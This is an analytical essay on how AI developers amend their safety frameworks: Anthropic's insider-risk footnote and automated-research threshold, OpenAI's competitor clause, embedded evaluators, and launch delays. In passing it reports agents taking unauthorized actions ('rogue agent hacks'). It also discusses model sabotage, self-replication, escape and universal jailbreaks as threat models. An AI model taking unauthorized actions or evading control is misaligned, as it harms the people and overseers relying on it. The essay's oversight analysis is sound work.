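In its 2025 framework, OpenAI explained that it might check customers' identities, limit how much they could use a model, and gradually give more customers access. It could then argue that nobody with access would use the model to cause severe harm. OpenAI did not need to amend its framework to take this approach with Astra in September 2026, when it gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities before opening them to more defenders.

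Choosing trustworthy partners does little to stop a model from misbehaving on its own. Sharing a model only with partners also complicates reporting, because Anthropic's risk reports cover public models and the riskier internal ones, and such a model does not clearly belong to either group. Anthropic probably had to cover Mythos anyway, given the danger that led it to limit access. In May 2026, while the general release was still on hold, RSP 3.3 added rules for updates between risk reports. Those rules would help with a model that reaches partners between two reports, but the timing is the only evidence that Mythos prompted them.

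Contractors are another group between staff and the public. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological weapons filters on 133 million contractor chats. A clearer rule about who counts as a user might have helped, but the immediate remedy was to turn on the filters.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and it loses most of the safeguards in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI recognises three main arguments that a dangerous model is safe from misuse: the model will refuse to help, monitors will catch people who misuse it, or only trustworthy people have access. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot monitor or choose the users, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing. The remaining argument is that even a retrained model is not capable enough to cause severe harm.

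OpenAI therefore changed its testing rules. Under the 2025 framework, testers should fine-tune any model whose weights the company plans to release, so that the results show what an attacker could do with it. The company also treats releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can make earlier safety reports out of date. It wrote these rules before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, so it was preparing for a new use.

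Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered both release and internal access without a later amendment. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models for years, but under the framework it would not release a model at its High risk level, and only a core research team could use such a model until Meta had reduced the risk.

### Agents that work for long periods

Agents are the case that least supports the idea that new uses force stronger rules. OpenAI's 2023 framework was in one respect stricter about them than the 2025 version. Under the 2023 framework, a model that could survive and copy itself in the outside world with little human instruction would have reached the Critical level for autonomy, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards reduced the risk. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI might respond to such an ability by making it a tracked category.

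OpenAI said its account of how this ability could cause harm was not yet mature enough for a tracked category. It gave the same reason for long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The company promised to decide later how this ability should affect its safeguards for internal and external deployment. That may be reasonable for a subject that is hard to measure, but OpenAI loosened the rule just as agents were becoming products.

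The new wording was also unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a model with High cybersecurity abilities might need safeguards against misalignment only if it was also capable of long-range autonomy. Ten months later, OpenAI cited this ambiguity to defend its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. A new kind of model gave the company a good reason to clarify the text, but OpenAI did not have to do so before the release.

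OpenAI has dealt with agent products mainly through documents other than its safety framework. For ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, it adapted some tests in the system card, its published report on a particular model or product. Because the agent could always browse, testers compared it on factual questions with an older model that also had browsing turned on. OpenAI also treated the agent as possibly having High capability in biology, so the existing framework already required stronger safeguards.

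In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps their user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences for what a dot may do, and a separate check before a dot acts. By early November, OpenAI had not listed a new Preparedness Framework.

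It makes sense to put such rules in product documents because the framework is meant only for catastrophic harms, and an agent that emails the wrong person is far below that level. OpenAI also designed the framework to cope with new products, since a significant new feature can require a new safety report without changing the underlying policy. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's legal framework, which requires the company to revise a model's report if new integrations increase the risk.

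New ways of using models can give developers a reason to amend their frameworks, but usually don't force them to. Internal deployment came closest to forcing an amendment, because OpenAI's old definition of deployment excluded it. But OpenAI later introduced its most detailed internal rules without an amendment, and Anthropic began reporting on internal risks before its policy required regular reports. A developer can usually amend its framework, write a new report or add a rule to a product. Reports and product rules are quicker to change, but they leave the developer freer to drop a precaution later.

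## Are rules changed when a model is about to trigger them?

An amendment looks most suspicious when it comes just before a model that would have triggered the old rule. OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released o3 the next day. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research more gradually, redefining it three times in 2026 as its models approached it.

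### The footnote on insiders

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect model weights from thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. A footnote limits what the company promises about employees. In version 2.1 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to control "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, six weeks later, it promised to control only "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

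The new footnote counted any insider as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they had continuing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. On weapons, it worried mainly that many people might get access to an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic thought excluding them made little difference to the risk. For models that could automate junior research, it mainly feared that the model itself would sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft.

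The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, whereas one employee who published the weights would give everyone permanent access to a model without safeguards. The argument about sabotage also fits badly with the rest of the policy, which still required ASL-3 security for a model that could automate junior research. But it is reasonable for the first serious security standard not to require protection against the most trusted insiders, who are among the hardest thieves to stop.

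Anthropic made the change in May because it was about to launch Opus 4. The two arguments for the change don't explain its timing, because neither relied on anything the company had learned since version 2.1. Before Anthropic could release a model under ASL-3, its staff had to write a report showing how they had met each requirement, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve it. Opus 4 was the first model to go through this process, so for the first time someone had to say which employees the controls would stop.

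That person may have found "most insider risk" too vague to certify, or found that Anthropic could not meet the requirement. Critics suspected the second and accused the company of quietly weakening the requirement to one it could meet. They also complained that Anthropic had not said how many employees could get access, or what counted as a system that processes weights. In a later argument over whether "insiders" included staff at the data centres that hold the weights, one critic estimated that the wider reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers had assumed 50 to 100.

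No public evidence shows whether Anthropic would have failed the old standard. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to abolish continuing high-level access to the weights and to grant temporary access sparingly. That plan would have left few employees with continuing access, but the new footnote excluded anyone who could even request temporary access. Under the old wording, a shortfall would have obliged Anthropic to find equally strong interim measures or withhold the model, a risk the amendment removed.

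Anthropic had also changed a rule that was about to apply in version 2.1, issued seven weeks before the launch. It dropped a commitment to define its ASL-4 evaluations by the time it developed ASL-3 models, which would have come due with Opus 4. It explained that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also met part of the old commitment by adding a threshold above ASL-3 for help to state weapons programmes. A search for revisions made within a few days of a launch would miss this one.

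### How often would this happen by chance?

Anthropic launched models on six dates in 2025: 24 February (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 22 May (Opus 4 and Sonnet 4), 5 August (Opus 4.1), 29 September (Sonnet 4.5), 15 October (Haiku 4.5) and 24 November (Opus 4.5). The eight-day periods before these launches do not overlap, so together they cover 48 days. A random date in 2025 would have about a 13% chance of falling in one of them.

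Anthropic revised the RSP twice that year. If the two dates had been random, each would have had an 87% chance of missing every period just before a launch, so the chance of at least one falling in such a period would have been about 25% (1 − 0.87²).

**Chance that a revision on a random date in 2025 would fall shortly before an Anthropic launch (this reference's own calculation)**

| Launches and period counted | One revision | At least one of two revisions |
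|---|---|---|
| Any of the six launches, within 8 days | 48/365 = 13% | 25% |
| Any of the six launches, within 30 days | 166/365 = 45% | 70% |
| Opus 4 only, within 8 days | 8/365 = 2% | 4% |

The 30-day periods cover 166 days rather than 180 because the periods before Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 overlap by two weeks. A revision made up to 30 days before a launch is no evidence that the two are connected. Even an eight-day gap is weak evidence by itself, since one would occur by chance in about a quarter of such years.

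The footnote is more suspicious than that because it concerned the standard that Opus 4 was about to trigger. The same amendment would not have looked so well timed before any of the other five launches, and the probability that one of two revisions would fall in the eight days before Opus 4 by chance is only about 4%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against coincidence, because the eight-day period was chosen afterwards to match the gap. Even if the timing was not a coincidence, it doesn't reveal the motive, because a company that rereads its rules before a launch and finds one unclear would amend it at the same time as a company that wants to escape it.

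Launch dates are also an imperfect guide to when a company first has a model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a laboratory can already be using a model while the public knows only about the previous generation. According to Amodei, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in the month it issued RSP 3.0, before even selected partners could use them. The models cannot have prompted the revision, which had been in progress for a year, but they may have influenced when Anthropic finished it. Comparing the policy with public launches would not have revealed this.

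### A new framework the day before o3

OpenAI revised its framework just one day before launching a model, which is hard to attribute to chance. Even if OpenAI released a model every month, a random date would fall on the day before a release only about 3% of the time.

OpenAI almost certainly coordinated the two dates, but it had an ordinary reason to do so. It published its test results for o3 and the smaller o4-mini under the new framework, and readers needed the framework to understand the results. It had also said in February that a revision was coming.

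The timing would count against OpenAI only if o3 would have triggered a rule that the revision removed. OpenAI judged that o3 did not reach the High level in any of the three areas it still tracked: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracked persuasion, so it did not have to rate o3 on that. But it had rated its earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini as Medium for persuasion, and the old framework allowed the release of Medium models. The old rule would have stopped o3 only if o3 had reached High for persuasion, one level above those models, and no published result suggests that it did. OpenAI's revision came closer to a launch than Anthropic's footnote did, but the link between the amended rule and the new model is weaker.

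### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's models approached this threshold over about a year and a half, and the company changed the definition several times along the way.

**Anthropic's threshold for automated research, March 2025 to November 2026**

| Date | Document | What Anthropic decided |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | Two levels: replacing an entry-level researcher, and doubling the rate of progress |
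| 10 February 2026 | Note on Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower level not crossed, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Threshold set at two years' progress in one |
| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 | Doubling refers to AI capabilities; replacing the whole research staff also counts; AI must be a plausible cause of the doubling |
| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Faster research does not count if overall progress fails to double |
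| August 2026 | Risk report | Threshold not met, but with less confidence than before |
| 10 November 2026 | Amended share prospectus | Threshold met, on the basis of expected progress |

The two levels of March 2025 had different requirements. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security and a written argument that it had contained the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. If AI could double the rate of progress, the company would need at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop state-backed thieves.

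By February 2026, the lower level was close. Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show how far Opus 4.6 was from it, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR had earlier found that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its judgement, partly because the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

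Two weeks after admitting how hard the lower level was to rule out, Anthropic issued RSP 3.0, which no longer used the entry-level researcher as its test. Anthropic would have gained little by moving the threshold to keep a model from crossing it, though the change looks like an attempt to do that. ASL-3 security had been in place since the previous May, and the company was already writing sabotage reports on its most capable models. The change mainly let Anthropic avoid announcing that a model had crossed the threshold.

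Version 3.1 clarified that the doubling referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' output. This made a bigger difference than its description as minor suggests. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the gap between the two measures. Better algorithms are only one source of progress; growing computing power for training is another. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

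Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling that rate takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster. Under the other reading of version 3.0, Anthropic would have reached the threshold far earlier, when AI doubled its researchers' output.

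That does not make the clarification an evasion, since it restored the meaning the threshold had in RSP 2.0. It is harder to tell whether the revision of 8 July was one. Anthropic gave a sensible reason for it, but the change made the threshold harder to meet, and it took effect a week before 15 July, the cutoff for the August risk report's assessment of the company's models.

### A speed-up just under two

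In its August report, Anthropic was less sure that its models were safe than it had been in February. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and reported signs that AI was accelerating its research. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident" that it had not met the threshold. But Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration had "not yet" reached a factor of two.

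METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July, so the public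 conclusion may well have been right, but Anthropic stated it more firmly than its own evidence supported.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. METR's wider investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Uncertainty in each model's score alone gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. It also drew on stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate.

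When the evidence is this uncertain, a company can keep finding that it is slightly below a threshold without changing its policy. Anthropic's estimates rose over the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a September company report on a new model and about 1.7 in a later one.

### The November determination

In a document for investors, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Its original prospectus of 26 October warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed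 it already.

The second amendment followed on 10 November. According to Zinner, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall pace of progress, not on anything it had seen in its current models. The day before, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because there is more than one way to meet the threshold. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its research staff, but it expected the pace of progress to double.

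An expected doubling had counted since at least March 2025, when the upper level covered acceleration that Anthropic had "observed or projected". A threshold that includes projections can give an earlier warning, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced the models. It also gives the company more discretion over when to declare the threshold met. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment included its forecasts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it could have made the same announcement in August.

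Anthropic kept expected progress in the threshold's definition in all its 2026 revisions, which suggests that avoiding the threshold was not its overriding aim. It announced the crossing while it was trying to sell shares to the public. It may also have had a legal motive for candour, since a prospectus that misleads investors can lead to lawsuits. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

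Crossing the threshold also had much lighter consequences for Anthropic than it once would have. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model at the upper level without safeguards that it had yet to specify. By November, it only had to carry out its own plans. It said it was still "evaluating the implications". Although the baselines differ, the acceleration might well have met the old definition too, since that definition did not require AI to cause the doubling.

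The successive definitions of the threshold therefore mattered less than the change in what would happen once it was met. Anthropic made that change eight and a half months before it met the threshold, so a search for revisions just before a launch would miss it. The change is still the clearest example of a developer relaxing a demanding requirement before it could apply, and Anthropic was open about making it.

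### When the rule stayed in place

Opus 4 is both a suspicious case and a counterexample. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing the safeguards because it expected its next models to run an increasing risk of crossing the threshold, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need them. It then applied them to Opus 4 before establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic called this "a precautionary and provisional action" in its announcement, which the website AI for Less Suffering reproduces. It did not extend the safeguards to every new model. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, and ruled out the need for them.

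Anthropic would have avoided far more work by raising the weapons threshold than by amending a footnote, because it would have needed neither the classifiers nor the new security measures. It kept the threshold, accepted most of the work and relaxed one part of the standard. That is consistent with a developer that wanted to follow its policy but adjusted the part it found hardest or least useful, and not with one that rewrites any rule that would block a launch.

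OpenAI did not amend its framework when it classified Astra as Critical in September 2026. Anthropic had not amended the RSP by early December, three weeks after its November determination.

Developers can also avoid a rule's consequences by interpreting it narrowly instead of amending it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Gallagher describes a similar case at Google. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects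 that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

Because of such cases, judging developers only by their amendments is misleading. A company that can argue that an old evaluation covers a new model does not need to change its framework. In a list of revisions, it will look more faithful to its rules than a company that openly amends its framework and explains why.

Mowshowitz expects a developer to change its threshold, or otherwise ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed a threshold, regardless of the framework's wording. He accepts that rules can sometimes be loosened, since developers would otherwise be afraid to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and he thinks developers should sometimes keep to a rule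 even after they have come to consider it mistaken.

Anthropic's footnote fits the first half of his prediction, because the company thought the excluded insiders added little risk. The November determination doesn't fit it, because Anthropic declared the threshold met even though both it and METR considered the risk from the July models low. But that declaration had few consequences, so it was not a severe test of whether the company would keep a rule that hurt its interests.

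## How much does competition explain?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mainly because it feared falling behind. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had allowed itself to respond to careless rivals. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, such fears can lead two companies to an outcome that neither wants.

### When loosening pays

Suppose two developers share a market worth 12 units. If both have strict safeguards, or both have loose ones, each gets half. If only one has loose safeguards, it releases its models sooner and takes 10 units, leaving 2 for its rival. But loose safeguards make a serious accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both companies because customers and governments would trust the whole industry less. Suppose, then, that each developer with loose safeguards lowers its own expected earnings and its rival's by 3 units each.

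**Payoffs for developer A, then developer B (this reference's own example)**

| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **A loose** | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whether B is strict or loose, A gains 1 unit by loosening (7 instead of 6 if B is strict, 0 instead of −1 if B is loose). The same is true for B, so both loosen, and each gets 0 instead of the 6 they would each get if both stayed strict.

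A developer that loosens its framework gains 4 units of business and takes on 3 units of accident risk, which leaves it 1 unit ahead. If it put its own accident risk at 5 units, it would stay strict whatever its rival did. Neither developer counts the harm it does to the other, or to the rest of the world, which could be far larger.

A legal penalty can change the result. If a developer expects to pay 2 units in fines for loosening its safeguards, loosening earns it 5 against a strict rival and −2 against a loose one, so it does better by staying strict in both cases. The fine has to be larger if violations are hard to detect. A regulator that catches one violation in ten would need a fine of more than 10 units to outweigh the 1-unit gain from loosening.

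An agreement is more fragile because each side can still gain by secretly breaking it. Suppose the two companies expect to compete for ten quarters, and each promises to stay strict for as long as the other does. A company that keeps the promise earns 6 units a quarter, or 60 in total. One that cheats earns 7 units a quarter until its rival notices, and nothing afterwards. If the rival notices after two quarters, the cheat earns only 14 units. Cheating earns more than keeping the promise only if it stays hidden for at least nine quarters. But if both companies expect the next model to settle the race, there are no later quarters in which to punish cheating, so a company earns 7 units by cheating and 6 by keeping its promise.

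Anthropic's proposals for slowing down involve coordination between AI developers. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that placing outside evaluators inside AI companies would make it possible to verify promises to slow down. He added that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. An analysis from Fudan University describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause as conditional and collective, because laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and let others verify that they had.

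### The competitor clauses

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements for a kind of risk if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

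The argument for the clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what is already available. A terrorist who can already get help from a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second one. The argument is weaker for models that might act against their developers, because each poorly controlled model is another that could escape. It can also mislead when several companies use it, since each may call its own contribution small while together they make the danger much larger.

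The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far competition could weaken safeguards. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's rule could not keep undercutting each other, because the one with weaker safeguards could not lower them further. However, if a third company had almost no safeguards, both could lower theirs nearly to its level, provided they judged that the overall risk would hardly change.

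Three other developers had already written rivals into their frameworks, some less directly.

**Language on competitors in four safety frameworks**

| Framework | Circumstances | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
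| Meta (February 2025) | People could already cause the harm without Meta's model | Place the model below the threshold | None specific to competitors |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm the facts, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, tell the public, and stay more protective than the rival |

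Google DeepMind gave itself the most discretion to hold back precautions if competitors don't take them. It reasoned that some precautions do society much less good unless every relevant developer takes them, and wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It does not have to find that a particular rival has done anything dangerous before holding back, and it has not promised to announce such a decision.

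Under Meta's first framework, a model reaches the top risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta has described. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own did not meet this threshold. The framework has no separate clause about competitors, but because the threshold itself includes this comparison, Meta could take a rival's release into account without appearing to relax a rule.

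Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that its own models would add only a small extra risk, but unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more careful than the rival. OpenAI's clause, the last of the four, was therefore the most restrictive, at least as written.

No developer appears to have publicly invoked any of this language. Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026 without having used it, and RSP 3.0 instead ties some promised delays to what competitors do. OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment and has not done so. When critics challenged its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on ambiguous wording elsewhere in the framework. Silence from Google DeepMind and Meta is less informative, because neither would have to disclose an adjustment.

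The clauses may have gone unused because their conditions are hard to meet. To use its clause, OpenAI would have to establish what safeguards a rival has, which is difficult from outside, and then publicly accuse that rival of carelessness while lowering its own standards. Interpreting a rule narrowly or rewriting it attracts less attention. The clauses show that developers were thinking about rivals when they wrote their frameworks, but not that competition has since led any of them to lower a particular safeguard.

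### The race to the top

Dario Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces then push others to copy it. He says that many of the people Anthropic has hired came because of a practice like this, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

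Amodei does not deny that commercial competition also creates a race to the bottom. His claim in effect adds a reward for strictness to the payoff table. If better recruits, more loyal customers and favourable press were worth more than 1 unit to a strict developer, it would no longer gain by loosening its framework. But he gives no figures for the effect and does not name a practice that spread through recruits.

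Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this recruiting effect but points out that job candidates may praise Anthropic's practices to show that they would fit in there. Rivals may then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so its rivals have reason to copy its racing as well as its safety practices. He considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate and thinks it does too little to justify a faster race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the safety case for leading.

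The spread of safety frameworks gives his theory some support. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. By December 2025, developers' policies had enough elements in common for METR to publish an updated survey of them. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon waited until February 2025, after the Seoul pledge, so Anthropic's example alone had not been enough to move them. OpenAI's timing is also ambiguous, because a company that can publish a detailed policy within three months may already have been working on one.

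Frameworks were also easy to copy at first. In 2023 and early 2024, the strictest safeguards applied only to models that nobody had yet built, so a company could gain a reputation for caution without delaying a product. Companies could copy exceptions as well as promises. Anthropic's first RSP had an emergency exception, and by April 2025 three other developers had language with a similar effect, although that does not prove they copied it.

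### Evaluators inside the companies

A more demanding practice is a better test of the theory. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whether or not its rivals did the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge on 12 September.

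The two companies have since set up rather different programmes.

**Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, as announced in October and November 2026**

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR; also SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like" for the METR team, with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, data, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
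| Scope | General assessment of risks | Specific questions about alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove certain sensitive findings | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information (terms for Apollo Research) |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. OpenAI's pilot also embedded people in the company, but only for limited periods and purposes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the systems that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

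Several safety researchers said this was much less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thought it important for evaluators to talk to employees, who can tell them what they have missed.

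Evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. It may tell readers if OpenAI refuses, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

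Altman's quick pledge is good evidence that Anthropic's example put pressure on OpenAI, though the pressure probably did not come through recruiting. Hardly any candidates could have chosen Anthropic because of its pledge, and told OpenAI so, before Altman responded. The pressure more likely came from publicity, especially as OpenAI was still facing criticism over the Hugging Face break-in.

The break-in might have led OpenAI to invite evaluators even without Anthropic's pledge. OpenAI was already used to some outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 22 September 2026) reports that OpenAI had published its own principles for outside assessments, including time to fix problems before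 evaluators publish them.

The White House then gave both companies another reason. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed at the end of September to a plan that emphasised independent audits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both this agreement and the company's own earlier commitment. OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling the White House agreement and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge.

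The agreement came more than two weeks after that pledge, so it cannot have prompted the pledge, but it may help explain why OpenAI delivered less. It called for partnerships with outside auditors or evaluators, which a company can form without treating those outsiders like employees. Competition for a good reputation seems to have led companies to make the promise quickly, but they have been slower to grant the access, which demands more of them, and have granted it only in part.

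Even Anthropic's version may provide a weaker check than Amodei suggested when he compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged the ties and shares a research centre with some employees of AI laboratories.

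METR's first results do not suggest that it is afraid to criticise Anthropic, since it reported that the company's August risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research. But Gyges's point about authority still holds. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the key evidence to avoid helping rivals. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Competition helped bring evaluators into both companies, but it also limited what METR could tell the public.

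### What the delays cost

Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June 2026 is harder to dismiss as a gesture. Amodei said the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. With a five-month lead, for example, a four-month wait would have left Anthropic only one month as the sole company offering customers such a model.

Outsiders cannot check the size of Anthropic's lead. By delaying, the company mainly gave up sales and customers, since it could still use the models in its own research. It also had selfish reasons to wait, because an attack carried out with Mythos would have damaged it badly. Mowshowitz doubts that it always had much choice in such decisions.

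The payoff table helps explain why a company might be more careful when it is ahead. The gain from loosening is 4 units because a rival can take customers from a strict developer. If no rival has a comparable model, a delay postpones sales but loses few customers permanently, so the gain might be only 2 units, less than the 3 units of accident risk. The decision on Mythos is therefore compatible with competition having a strong effect when rivals have comparable models.

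Anthropic slowed down again in the summer. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). About 150 product engineers also moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The engineers could go back only when their teams met certain security criteria.

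The measures announced on 30 November delayed different parts of Anthropic's work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and that this pause had already delayed some launches. Separately, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It also decided to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future models.

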